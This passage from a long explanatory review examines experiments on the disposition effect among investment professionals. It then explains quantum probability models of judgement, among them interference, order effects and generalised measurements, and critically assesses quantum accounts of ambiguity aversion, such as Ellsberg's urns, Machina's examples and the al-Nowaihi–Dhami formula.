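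Of the participants, 34 per cent showed the disposition effect, 17 per cent did the reverse, and the rest either sold in both cases or kept in both. Someone who decided each case by tossing a coin would show the effect a quarter of the time, so the gap between 34 and 17 per cent is more informative than the 34 per cent alone. When the researchers also required a participant's stated valuations to match her selling decisions, 26 per cent still showed the effect and only 4 per cent the reverse.

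Ambiguity made almost no difference to the disposition effect, which appeared in 34 per cent of participants who knew the mix of assets and 35 per cent of those who did not. This comparison is the experiment's most direct evidence against ambiguity as the cause, because it does not depend on the smooth model or on any assumed shape of utility.

The individual measurements are consistent with this. Of the participants who showed the disposition effect, only 7 per cent disliked uncertainty about the type after a rise and liked it after a fall. Most professionals liked it in both cases, possibly because they felt competent to judge an asset. Only 19 per cent of those who showed the effect avoided risk after a rise and sought it after a fall, as prospect theory requires, while 29 per cent did the opposite. Of the participants who showed the reverse of the disposition effect, 54 per cent had the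 attitudes to risk that should have produced the disposition effect.

Beliefs fitted the data much better. On average, participants put the probability that the asset was good below 75 per cent after a rise and above 25 per cent after a fall. Participants whose beliefs responded less to the news were more likely to show the disposition effect, in every subsample and in both treatments. Changes in attitude to risk or ambiguity had no significant effect in the main regressions, and the estimates sometimes had the opposite sign to the one predicted.

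This result calls for caution, partly because the average payment of €11 may be too little to bring out strong feelings about risk. Each person's attitude was estimated from a few answers, and noise in these estimates could hide a real influence. The researchers accept that their sample may have been too small to detect one. They also fixed the asset's price movements in advance, so participants had no reason to think about what other traders were doing.

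### What remains unexplained

Updating beliefs too little accounts for the behaviour of many of these professionals, but it does not explain the jump that Kaustia found. There is no reason for an owner's belief about a share's prospects to change abruptly at the purchase price. Realisation utility gives that price a special role, since the purchase price determines whether a sale counts as a gain or a loss. But realisation utility alone does not explain why the disposition effect reverses in funds, because the value function does not include the wish to avoid blame.

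These models also do not explain why the disposition effect depends on the rest of the portfolio. Barberis and Xiong assume, as the informal argument did, that an investor gets utility from each stock separately, and the professionals in the experiment owned only one asset.

The experiment also does not show why people update too little. They may be unsure what a price change means and so stay near their first estimate, or they may believe that a run of rises has to end. The researchers suggest asking participants how confident they are in their revised beliefs. Those who are unsure should report doubt, while those who expect a reversal should report confidence.

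## Quantum probability: belief states, interference and order effects

Classical explanations of the disposition effect change the assumptions about investors' preferences or how far they revise their beliefs, but they keep the law of total probability. Quantum models replace this law with the rules of quantum probability, in which beliefs are vectors and events are subspaces (lines or planes through the origin, and their equivalents in more dimensions). The probability of an event is the squared length of the belief vector's projection onto that event's subspace.

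The models use the probability rules of quantum mechanics "without the physics", as Huang, Epping and colleagues (2025) describe the field in *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*. Tull and Ozawa (2026) note in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* that a quantum description of judgements may be correct even when the underlying system is classical, such as a network of neurons.

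### Belief states and the Born rule

Suppose a trader has a company report that she could read either way. She may have to answer two questions. The signal question is whether the report is good news (S+) or bad news (S−). The price question is whether the share price will rise (P+) or fall (P−) over the next month.

On a sheet of paper, draw S+ as an arrow of length 1 pointing right and S− as an arrow of length 1 pointing up. They are perpendicular because the two answers exclude each other. P+ and P− are another perpendicular pair, turned anticlockwise by 30°, so P+ points 30° above S+. Each pair is a basis, meaning that any arrow on the sheet is a sum of multiples of the two. The trader's belief state, written ψ, is also an arrow of length 1. It lies 45° from S+, on the same side as P+, and therefore 15° from P+. In coordinates, with the S+ direction first:

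- S+ = (1, 0) and S− = (0, 1)
- P+ = (0.866, 0.5) and P− = (−0.5, 0.866)
- ψ = (0.707, 0.707)

So ψ = 0.707 S+ + 0.707 S−. This is a superposition, a belief state that combines several definite beliefs without being any one of them.

The probability of an answer is the squared length of the projection of ψ onto the line of that answer. This is the Born rule, named after the physicist Max Born. The projection runs from the origin to the foot of the perpendicular from the tip of ψ to the line, and its length is the cosine of the angle between ψ and the arrow for the answer. The probability that the trader calls the report good is therefore 0.707² = 0.5. The probability that she predicts a rise is cos²15° = 0.933, and the probability that she predicts a fall is cos²75° = 0.067. The probabilities of a rise and a fall always add up to one by Pythagoras' theorem, because the two projections are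 the sides of a right-angled triangle whose hypotenuse is ψ, which has length one.

### What an answer does to the belief state

Once the trader has answered, her belief state moves to the axis of her answer. Formally, the new state is the projection of the old one, stretched back to length 1. If she decides that the report is good, her state becomes S+, and the chance that she then predicts a rise is

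P(P+ given S+) = cos²30° = 0.75.

If she decides that the report is bad, the angle to P+ is 60°, so P(P+ given S−) = cos²60° = 0.25. This step replaces Bayes' rule. The psychological idea is that she had no settled view of the report until she had to give one, and that forming one changed how she thinks about the share.

If she is asked the signal question again at once, she is certain to give the same answer, because her state already lies on that axis. But she is then uncertain about the price, because no arrow lies along both a signal axis and a price axis. She can never be certain about both questions at once, so researchers call them incompatible. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* explains this as a change of viewpoint, in which a person has to switch from one pair of axes to the other to answer the second question.

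### The interference term

Now suppose that nobody asks about the report and the trader simply predicts the price. The Born rule gives a 0.933 chance that she predicts a rise. The law of total probability gives

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5.

The difference of 0.433 is the interference term, the amount by which a quantum probability differs from the value given by the law of total probability.

Interference arises because quantum probability adds lengths before squaring them. The belief state has an S+ part and an S− part, each of length √0.5. The S+ part projects onto P+ with length √0.5 × √0.75 = 0.612, and the S− part with length √0.5 × √0.25 = 0.354. Together they give 0.966, whose square is 0.933. A classical calculation squares each length first and gets 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5. The difference is the cross term from expanding the square, 2 × 0.612 × 0.354 = 0.433.

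In the full theory the coordinates may be complex numbers, each of which has a length and a direction, like a small arrow. The two contributions can then point in different directions, with an angle θ between them. Laid tip to tail, arrows of lengths r and s have a sum whose squared length is r² + s² + 2rs cosθ, by the cosine rule. Putting in the two lengths gives the general formula:

P(P+) = P(S+) × P(P+ given S+) + P(S−) × P(P+ given S−) + 2cosθ × √(P(S+) × P(P+ given S+) × P(S−) × P(P+ given S−)).

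The first two terms are the law of total probability, and the last is the interference term. In the example θ is 0°, so the contributions reinforce each other fully. At 90° the interference term vanishes and the probability is the classical 0.5. At 180° the contributions partly cancel, and the probability of predicting a rise falls to (0.612 − 0.354)² = 0.067. With everything else fixed, varying θ can move the probability anywhere from 0.067 to 0.933.

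The interference terms must sum to zero across all the answers to a question, because the probabilities sum to one with or without them. Here the term is +0.433 for a rise and −0.433 for a fall. The value of cosθ must lie between −1 and 1, which limits how large a departure from the classical total the model can fit.

Tull and Ozawa give a real case. Participants in an experiment looked at pictures of faces and chose whether to attack or withdraw. In one condition they first had to class the face as a good guy or a bad guy. Then 7 per cent of responses were "good guy, attack" and 52 per cent "bad guy, attack", a total of 59 per cent. When participants only had to choose an action, 69 per cent attacked. The interference term is therefore 0.10, which gives

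cosθ = 0.10 ÷ (2 × √(0.07 × 0.52)) = 0.26,

or an angle of about 75°. This is a fit and not a prediction, because the researcher works out θ from the very number that needs explaining. For another set of faces no angle exists, since the cosine would have to lie outside its limits. *A model of quantum-like decision-making with applications to psychology and cognitive science* (2007) likewise notes that some violations of total probability do not fit the cosine formula and need a different, "hyperbolic" kind of interference.

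### Order effects

An order effect is a change in the probabilities of answers when the same questions or signals come in a different order. If the trader judges the report first, the probability that she calls it good and then predicts a rise is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If she predicts the price first, the probability of the same two answers is 0.933 × 0.75 = 0.700. The table gives all four combinations.

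| Answers | Signal question first | Price question first |
|---|---|---|
| Good report, rise | 0.375 | 0.700 |
| Good report, fall | 0.125 | 0.017 |
| Bad report, rise | 0.125 | 0.233 |
| Bad report, fall | 0.375 | 0.050 |

Judging the report first lowers the overall chance of predicting a rise from 0.933 to 0.5. Predicting the price first raises the chance of calling the report good from 0.5 to 0.717. Each change equals the interference term with its sign reversed, as *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) shows.

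In classical probability, "the report is good and the price will rise" is a single event with the same probability whichever half comes first. *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* explains that a classical model can still produce order effects if it treats an answer given first and the same answer given second as different events. An order effect in a survey is therefore not enough to show that people follow quantum rules.

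In the table, the chance that the two answers agree (good and rise, or bad and fall) is 0.75 in both orders. Tull and Ozawa prove that the chance of agreement is the same in both orders for any two yes-or-no questions modelled by projections, whatever the belief state and the angle between the axes. Researchers call this the QQ equality, and they can test it without fitting an angle.

Order effects and interference both disappear if the two questions share the same axes. Different questions can share axes in a larger space, such as one with four perpendicular axes, one for each row of the table. Every belief state then assigns an ordinary probability to each combination of answers, and the model becomes classical. The calculus does not determine which questions are incompatible, so the modeller has to decide for each pair, and can easily do so after seeing the data.

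Projection models have the awkward consequence that people may change their answer when a question is repeated after a different one. Suppose the trader calls the report good, predicts the price, and then judges the report again. She still calls it good with probability 0.75 if she predicted a rise and 0.25 if she predicted a fall. Overall she repeats her first answer with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this kind of prediction on 325 participants and reported that it held. But Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, expect someone with a working memory to repeat her answer. No projection model can produce both perfectly repeated answers and order effects, because projections allow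 both A–B–A and B–A–B repetition only when the questions are compatible, and compatible questions have no order effects.

### Superposition and mixture

Most data come from groups, whose members may hold different beliefs. A mixed state represents such a group as a weighted collection of belief states. For example, one group might have 100 traders who all have the belief state ψ, and another might have 50 traders convinced that the report is good and 50 convinced that it is bad. If asked about the report, about half of each group will call it good. If asked about the price instead, the expected share who predict a rise is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 in the divided group and 0.933 in the group with state ψ.

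Asking the undecided traders about the report turns them into the divided group, even if nobody records their answers. Interference can therefore appear only among people who have not already settled the question. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) concludes that experimenters must avoid choices that many participants have considered before. Professional investors have presumably thought about the usual questions many times, so interference may be hard to find among them.

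Interference can also cancel out within a group. Suppose half the traders have the state ψ and the other half have the state (0.707, −0.707), which lies 45° from S+ on the other side. A trader in either state calls the report good with probability 0.5, but the probabilities of predicting a rise are 0.933 and 0.067. These average 0.5, as in the divided group. No question that has the same axes for everyone can distinguish these two populations. Khrennikov and Basieva (2014), in *Quantum model for psychological measurements*, show more generally that one mixed state can come from different collections of belief states. Group data can therefore obey the law of total probability even when individual members have no settled view.

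### Double stochasticity

The simplest quantum model puts a strict condition on how people respond to news. These are the conditional probabilities from the example:

| | After judging the report good | After judging the report bad | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a rise | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Predicts a fall | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each column adds up to one in any theory, because the trader must predict something. In a two-dimensional model where each answer is a single axis, each row does too. The entries in the first row, for example, are the squared coordinates of the arrow P+ on the signal axes, and they add up to one because P+ has length 1. Mathematicians call such a table doubly stochastic.

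The same geometry makes P(S+ given P+) equal to P(P+ given S+), since both depend only on the angle between the two arrows. Under Bayes' rule, these two probabilities are equal only when S+ and P+ have the same prior probability. Once the modeller has chosen 0.75, all eight conditional probabilities, four in each order, are fixed.

The simple quantum model requires the table of conditional probabilities to be doubly stochastic, meaning that each row and each column adds up to 1. People have no reason to choose in a way that meets this condition. If 70 per cent of investors buy a share after good results and 60 per cent buy after poor ones, the row for buying adds up to 1.3. The model would require exactly 30 per cent to buy after poor results. *Quantum-like Description of Probabilistic Data from Shafir-Tversky Experiments* (2007) reports that the tables from well-known gambling and prisoner's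 dilemma experiments are not doubly stochastic.

The condition also fails in survey data. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) checked 72 data sets, 70 of them from US national surveys. In 65 of them, the answers broke the condition in at least one statistical test. The other seven showed no order effect, so a classical model was enough. These results count against the simplest quantum model, but they do not refute the more general versions, which most researchers in the field already preferred.

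### Larger spaces and generalised measurements

One remedy is to add dimensions and let an answer cover a plane instead of a line, so that the conditional probabilities no longer have to match in the two directions. "The price will rise" might include a small rise and a large one, each with its own axis. After this answer, the trader's state lies in the plane, and its position there depends on her state beforehand. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues give the example of a line at 45° to a plane. Someone whose state is on the line gives the plane's answer with probability cos²45° = 0.5, but someone whose state is in the plane and at right angles to the line has no chance of giving the line's answer.

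It is hard to say what the additional axes stand for and how many there should be. Khrennikov and Basieva remark that a space covering everything that goes on in a mind might need millions or billions of dimensions. They prefer the usual alternative, a generalised measurement (positive operator-valued measure, or POVM), which keeps the small space and loosens the connection between an answer and its axis.

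For a belief state with coordinates x and y on the signal axes, the probabilities of the two predictions in the example are

P(rise) = (0.866x + 0.5y)² = 0.75x² + 0.25y² + 0.866xy

P(fall) = (−0.5x + 0.866y)² = 0.25x² + 0.75y² − 0.866xy.

They add up to x² + y², which is 1 for every belief state. Now suppose that one time in five the trader predicts a rise out of habit, without thinking about the share. The probabilities become

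P(rise) = 0.80x² + 0.40y² + 0.693xy

P(fall) = 0.20x² + 0.60y² − 0.693xy.

Neither expression is ever negative, and the two still add up to 1 for every belief state. A POVM is a set of expressions of this kind, one for each answer, that meets these two conditions. In the usual notation, each expression is written as a matrix, and the matrices add up to the identity matrix.

The chance of predicting a rise is now 0.80 after a report she judged good and 0.40 after one she judged bad. These add up to 1.2 rather than 1, so the table is no longer doubly stochastic. Interference still occurs, since for ψ the direct probability of predicting a rise is 0.946, while the classical total is 0.6.

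A POVM gives the probabilities of the answers but not the belief state that follows them. To specify both, a modeller needs what physicists call an instrument. Many instruments share the same POVM, so the modeller must also choose one. With a POVM, answers are also no longer exactly repeatable. A trader whose belief state lies along P− still predicts a rise one time in five, and after doing so may predict a fall when asked again.

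For this reason, Fuyama and colleagues prefer to keep sharp yes-or-no answers and change only the rule for updating the belief state after an answer. In their models, the two questions can share the same axes, and order effects come entirely from how answering changes the belief state. People can then repeat their earlier answers and still show order effects.

These generalisations make the models harder to refute. Khrennikov and Basieva show that with POVMs the coefficient in place of cosθ can exceed one, so the models can fit data that no angle could. Haven and Khrennikova (2018), in *A quantum-probabilistic paradigm*, go further in a model of investment choice by dropping the condition that the matrices add up to the identity. The probabilities then add up to one for the belief state that they fit to their data, but need not do so for other states. A good fit gives such a flexible model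 little support unless the model also predicts something that was not used to build it.

### Superposition and unknown odds

A superposition differs from the usual way of representing ambiguity, though it looks like a natural description of a trader who does not know the odds. The state ψ gives exact probabilities of 0.5 that she calls the report good and 0.933 that she predicts a rise, but it gives no joint probability for the two answers that holds regardless of which question comes first.

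Economists often represent ambiguity as a set of possible probabilities. Suppose a trader has no idea how likely the report is to be good, but accepts that the chance of a rise is 0.75 if it is good and 0.25 if it is bad. Her probability of a rise could then be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Every member of the set obeys the law of total probability, so none can reach 0.933. If she judges each bet by its worst case, as in the max-min model that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, she treats a rise and a fall as each having probability 0.25.

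The two kinds of uncertainty can occur together. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) separates them for physical systems. An observer may not know which state a system is in, and the result of a measurement is uncertain even when the state is known. In the trading example, an analyst might know only that a trader's belief state lies between 30° and 60° from S+. The trader then has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 of calling the report good, and between 0.75 and 1 of predicting a rise.

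A superposition by itself therefore does not produce ambiguity aversion. In any single belief state, the probabilities of a drug's approval and refusal add up to one, so a single state, like subjective expected utility, cannot explain why an investor would prefer the bank's coin note to both the approval note and the refusal note. To reproduce that preference, a quantum model needs a further assumption, such as a belief state that changes with the bet on offer.

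## Quantum models of ambiguity aversion

A single belief state cannot produce ambiguity aversion, so quantum models need a further assumption about how people think when they do not know the odds. Researchers have tested these models mainly with bets on draws from urns, where the experimenter controls what people know.

### Ellsberg's urns and the classical repairs

In Ellsberg's two-urn example, urn I contains 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown proportion, and urn II contains 50 of each. A person wins $100 if she draws the colour she bet on. Ellsberg suggested that most people would not mind which colour they bet on, but would rather draw from urn II either way. As with the bank's three notes, no single probability fits both preferences, because red and black in urn I would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one.

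*Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (Sozzo, 2019) reports a test in which 200 people chose between two urns, once for a bet on red and once for a bet on black. Of these, 158 chose urn II both times, 26 chose urn I both times, and 16 switched. Urn II was chosen by 82 per cent for red and 84 per cent for black. The questionnaire did not let people say they were indifferent, so someone who thought the colours equally likely could choose any pair without contradicting themselves. But if most people had been indifferent, the four pairs of answers should have been about equally common.

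Economists have modified the classical theory in several ways to account for ambiguity aversion. In the maxmin model, people judge each bet by its worst case. A person who thinks that urn I contains between 40 and 60 red balls treats a bet on either colour as having a 40 per cent chance of winning, so she prefers urn II whichever colour she bets on.

Choquet expected utility, which David Schmeidler published in 1989, gives each event a single weight but does not require the weights of separate events to add up. Red and black in urn I might each have a weight of 0.4, although "red or black" has a weight of 1. To value a bet with several prizes, the rule takes the smallest prize and adds each increase to the next larger prize, multiplied by the weight of winning at least that larger prize. If a person values money at face value, a bet that pays $100 on red and $50 on black is worth 50 + 0.4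 × 50 = $70 to her.

The smooth model also fits the choices. If a person thinks urn I is equally likely to contain 20 or 80 red balls, and her function φ is the square root, she values a bet on either colour the same as a known 45 per cent chance of winning.

In 2009 Mark Machina proposed two examples that these models have difficulty explaining. In the reflection example, an urn contains 20 balls, of which ten are red or yellow and ten are black or green. The proportions within each ten are unknown. The bets pay as follows.

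| Bet | Red | Yellow | Black | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| B | $0 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| C | $25 | $50 | $25 | $0 |
| D | $25 | $25 | $50 | $0 |

Swapping red with green and yellow with black turns bet A into bet D and bet B into bet C. A person knows equally little about both groups of ten, so if she prefers A to B, she should also prefer D to C. L'Haridon and Placido found this pattern in a 2010 experiment.

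Choquet expected utility rules out preferring A to B and D to C. Bets A and B both pay at least $25 unless the ball is red, so A is better only if yellow has a larger weight than black. The same comparison decides between C and D, so a person who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. A maxmin chooser who allows for every possible mix values both A and B at $12.50 and has no reason to prefer A. In the smooth model, an ambiguity-averse person who has the same beliefs about the two groups should prefer B, because B's value depends on both unknown proportions and therefore varies less.

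### A state that changes with the bet

Aerts, Haven and Sozzo (2016), in *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework*, respond to these failures with a theory in which the probabilities depend on the choice a person is considering. The state in their framework represents the situation as the question describes it, such as an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportion, rather than anyone's beliefs, and it is the same for everyone who reads the question. Pisano and Sozzo (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, treat a decision as an interaction in which the person changes this state by thinking about the situation.

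The events "red" and "black" are two perpendicular axes. An act, such as a bet, is an operator, a matrix that assigns an expected utility to every state. If the state has coordinates x on the red axis and y on the black axis, the Born rule gives red the probability x² and black the probability y². The operator for a bet of $100 on red then gives

x² × U(100) + y² × U(0),

which is ordinary expected utility with quantum probabilities.

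Both urns start in the neutral state (0.707, 0.707), where each colour has a probability of one half. When a person compares the two urns, she leaves the state of urn II unchanged, because she knows its contents. But her pondering moves the state of urn I, in a direction that depends on her attitude to ambiguity. If she dislikes ambiguity, the state becomes

- (√α, √(1 − α)) when she considers a bet on red
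- (√(1 − α), −√α) when she considers a bet on black

where α is a number below one half. The colour she would bet on has the probability α in both cases. If α is 0.3 and utility runs from 0 to 1, either bet on urn I has an expected utility of 0.3 and either bet on urn II has 0.5. She prefers urn II both times, as Ellsberg expected.

The same idea applies to Ellsberg's other example, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "yellow or black" than on "red or yellow". Aerts and colleagues represent a very ambiguity-averse person with a state close to "there are no black balls" in the first choice and close to "there are no yellow balls" in the second. For Machina's example, the state has to make yellow more likely than black when the person compares A with B, and black more likely than yellow when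 the person compares C with D.

The model reproduces all these choices, but it does not predict α. Sozzo estimates it from the 82 and 84 per cent who chose urn II. The expected utilities cannot give these percentages, since anyone with α below one half should choose urn II every time. Sozzo therefore adds a second step, in which the choice is itself a measurement with its own axis. The probability of choosing urn II becomes

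k × (1 − α) + (1 − k) × α,

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the direction of the axis and may differ between the two colours. In the neutral state, each urn has an even chance.

Sozzo's solution is α = 0.148, with k = 0.955 for red and 0.983 for black. But α = 0.1 fits exactly as well, with k = 0.9 and 0.925, and so does every other α from 0 to 0.16 with suitable values of k. The model has three adjustable parameters to fit two percentages, so the data leave α largely undetermined.

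The model also makes little use of the quantum formalism. All the bets share the red and black axes, so the expected utilities depend only on the squares of the coordinates, and the minus sign in the second state has no effect. A classical decision-maker who assigned probability α to whichever colour she was betting on would have the same preferences, as would a maxmin chooser whose probabilities of red ranged from α to 1 − α. In *The Ellsberg paradox*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2016) make a similar objection to an earlier model of the three-colour urn by Aerts, Sozzo and Tapia. They argue that the model's ratio of yellow to black was fitted to people's answers, and that other theories could explain those answers if they had the same freedom.

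Sozzo replies to the charge that such models are ad hoc by arguing that they follow from a general theory of decisions, which should be able to represent the data from any further test. This is a weak defence, because a theory that can represent any data cannot fail a test. Sozzo also concedes that the parameters are hard to interpret in behavioural terms at this stage.

### Fear and hope in investment decisions

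Earlier studies, including one by Viscusi and Chesson, found that people tend to avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely and to seek it when a gain is unlikely. The pattern reverses for losses. Researchers call the avoidance a fear effect and the seeking a hope effect.

Sozzo models an experiment by Ho, Keller and Keltyka, in which 40 MBA students chose between investments. A result above a benchmark counted as a gain and a result below it as a loss. The benchmark was a 16 per cent return on investment (ROI) in one part of the experiment and a 15 per cent internal rate of return (IRR), another measure of profitability, in the other. The probability of a gain or loss was known for one option and given only as a range for the other.

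| Scenario | Known option | Ambiguous option | Chose the known option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, ROI | 63% | 42–84% | 66% |
| Gain, IRR | 68% | 47–89% | 62% |
| Loss, ROI | 60% | 40–80% | 41% |
| Loss, IRR | 65% | 45–85% | 35% |

Most students avoided the ambiguous option when a gain was likely and chose it when a loss was likely. With 40 people, however, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so each result is only one to two standard errors from an even split. The experiment did not test low probabilities, so it could not show the reversal.

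In the model, the ambiguous option's initial state gives a probability in the middle of its possible range. As a person ponders the option, this probability falls if it is high and rises if it is low, but stays within the range. The same rule covers gains and losses. Lowering a high chance of a gain makes the ambiguous option less attractive (fear), while lowering a high chance of a loss makes it more attractive (hope). Both effects reverse at low probabilities.

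Sozzo lowers the probability by 0.05 in all four cases, so the 68 per cent chance of a gain becomes 63 per cent. As with the urns, a separate choice measurement then produces the percentages in the table. Here, though, Sozzo does not require an even split in the unchanged state, so the axis of that measurement can be chosen to fit any percentage, with any shift or none. The data therefore do not support the value of 0.05, and the model does not determine the boundary between high and low probabilities.

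Explanations of the disposition effect based on ambiguity require a similar pattern, in which people avoid ambiguity when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind. But the students chose between new projects with likely gains or likely losses, and none of them owned an asset that had already risen or fallen.

### An account based on interference

Franco (2007), in *Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory*, models ambiguity aversion with an interference term. In this model, a person pricing a bet is in a superposition of paying and not paying. The chance of winning is one half in either case, but the two possibilities interfere, so the person's judged chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × cosθ. Franco assumes that uncertainty makes cosθ negative, which lowers the price the person will pay.

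Franco infers the size of the interference from the price itself. In one experiment, people paid $17.94 on average for an even chance of $100, which gives an interference term of about −0.3. The account also has difficulty with Ellsberg's urns. Interference terms sum to zero across the answers to a question, so if interference lowers the judged chance of black, it raises that of red. The account can explain aversion to both bets only if the angle changes with the colour of the bet.

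### A quantum prediction without fitted numbers

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's model has no parameters to estimate. It addresses a finding that many theories of ambiguity struggle to explain, that the same people can avoid ambiguity at high probabilities and seek it at low ones. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2015) measured this with matching probabilities. A matching probability is the known chance of winning that a person finds exactly as good as a bet on an urn whose mix of colours is unknown. If one colour in ten wins, an ambiguity-neutral person should have a matching probability of 0.1, but the average in their Dutch sample of 666 people was 0.22. When nine colours in ten won, the average was 0.69, below the neutral value of 0.9.

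A smooth model cannot produce this reversal if its function φ bends the same way throughout, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami point out, although an S-shaped φ could. In a quantum model by Busemeyer and Bruza, the sign of a single parameter determines whether a person seeks or avoids ambiguity, so that model cannot produce both attitudes in one person either.

The new model assumes that people find "unknown proportions" too hard to think about and instead imagine an urn with only two balls. Each ball wins with probability p, the chance of winning with the known urn. The imagined urn has four possible contents: two winners, a winner followed by a loser, a loser followed by a winner, or two losers. Their probabilities are p², p(1 − p), p(1 − p) and (1 − p)², respectively.

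In classical probability, this simplification does not change the chance of drawing a winner, which is p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p, the same as for the known urn. In the quantum version, each of the four possible contents is an axis, and the coordinates of the state are the square roots of the four probabilities. For p = 0.5, the state is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The calculation then has three steps.

1. Project the state onto the three axes with at least one winning ball and stretch it back to length 1. The result is (0.577, 0.577, 0.577, 0), which al-Nowaihi and Dhami take as the state after a winning ball has been drawn.
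2. Find the length of each route from the first state to the second, by way of one of the three axes. Each has length 0.5 × 0.577 = 0.289.
3. Add the lengths of the two mixed routes before squaring, because nobody could tell from the urn which ball went in first. This gives (0.289 + 0.289)² = 0.333. Square the route through two winning balls separately, which gives 0.083.

The total is 0.417, so a person should treat a bet on the unknown urn like a known chance of 41.7 per cent. For any p, the formula is

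Q(p) = (p³ + 4p(1 − p)²) ÷ (2 − p).

Q is larger than p when p is below 0.4 and smaller when p is above 0.4, which gives ambiguity seeking at low probabilities and ambiguity aversion at medium and high ones.

The formula has no fitted parameters, but its result depends on modelling choices. For p = 0.5, it would give 0.75 if all three routes interfered and 0.25 if none did. The first step is also questionable, because the projection describes an urn that contains at least one winning ball, and a draw from an urn with one winning and one losing ball wins only half the time. The two colours' values of 0.417 add up to 0.833 rather than one because the model calculates each bet separately, and this shortfall produces the ambiguity aversion. The two-ball urn is a conjecture that still needs an independent test, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami acknowledge in their later work with Mengxing Wei.

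### How the prediction compares with experiments

*Quantum Decision Theory and the Ellsberg Paradox* (al-Nowaihi, Dhami and Wei, 2018) later tested the formula on 295 undergraduates at Qingdao Agricultural University in China. The students chose between sure sums of money and bets with a 10-yuan prize on boxes of 100 balls, one with known contents and one with unknown contents. The researchers used these choices to work out how much each bet was worth to each student, then assumed a particular shape of utility function to convert the values into matching probabilities. Excluding inconsistent answers left about 260 students for each probability.

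| Known chance | Prediction | Dutch sample | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.171 | 0.22 | 0.186 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.40 | 0.404 |
| 0.9 | 0.695 | 0.69 | 0.726 |

The prediction is close to the averages in both samples, and much closer than the classical values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but it is less accurate than the papers suggest. In the 2016 paper, al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that the gap between 0.171 and 0.22 is not statistically significant because they divide it by the standard deviation of individual answers, 0.25. A test of an average should use the standard error, which is about 0.01 for 666 people. The gap is about five standard errors, so the Dutch data are inconsistent with the prediction for low probabilities.

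The 2018 paper uses the correct standard error. The Chinese averages at 0.1 and 0.5 are consistent with the prediction. At 0.9 the average differs from the prediction by 2.39 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level the researchers chose. Among students with training in statistics, the prediction fails even at the 1 per cent level for 0.1 and 0.9.

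The researchers also compared their formula with the source-dependent model, a classical theory that transforms probabilities differently for known and unknown odds. They fitted the source-dependent model to the data for two of the three probabilities and used it to forecast the third. They report no significant difference in accuracy. The journal version, *Quantum Decision Theory, Bounded Rationality and the Ellsberg Paradox* (Wei, al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2019), repeats this conclusion.

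But the test statistic defined in the 2018 paper again divides by a standard deviation instead of a standard error, so the test could hardly have detected a difference. Multiplying the statistic by the square root of the sample size makes all three gaps significant. The quantum formula forecasts better at 0.1 and 0.5, and the source-dependent model does at 0.9. This is a respectable result for a formula with no parameters to estimate, although the classical model had to extrapolate from two points, which is harder.

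A sharper test would use probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9, where the formula is almost flat. It rises only from 0.417 at p = 0.5 to 0.458 at p = 0.7, whereas a straight line between the Dutch averages would give about 0.545 at 0.7. The quantum model therefore predicts that when seven colours in ten win, people will value the unknown urn less than a known 50% chance. This seems unlikely and would be easy to check.

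The model does not account for some established findings. People avoid ambiguity more strongly when they see the known and unknown urns together than when they see them separately, but Q is the same in both cases. Aerts and colleagues could accommodate this, since the comparison changes the state in their framework, but they could not predict by how much. Ambiguity aversion also disappears if people are sure that their choice is anonymous, which suggests that it comes partly from a fear of looking foolish. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2016) say that neither their model nor the classical ones explain this.

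A newer experiment challenges both classical and quantum models. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports that 55 per cent of a representative sample of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous one that always gave them a larger chance of winning. Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main reason for this preference. A maxmin chooser would take the ambiguous bet, because even its worst case is better. Sozzo's investment model predicts the same choice, since its probability never leaves the range of possible values.

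## An investment experiment: choosing after a gain, a loss or no news

The urn models deal with unstated odds. Haven and Khrennikova applied quantum probability to a different kind of uncertainty, in which an investor knows the odds but may not yet know whether her last investment made or lost money. Their experiment is a financial version of a gamble that psychologists have argued about since 1992.

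### The two-stage gamble

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir introduced the gamble in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992). They asked people to imagine they had just taken a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and then offered them the same bet again. In one condition people knew they had won the first bet, in another they knew they had lost it, and in a third they did not know the result.

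In one version, 98 people faced all three conditions, a week or more apart. After a win, 69 per cent played again, and after a loss 59 per cent did, but only 36 per cent played again without knowing the outcome. A version with 213 people in three separate groups gave similar rates of 69, 57 and 38 per cent. This pattern, in which people are less willing to act when they do not know an outcome than when they know it, whichever outcome it is, is called the disjunction effect.

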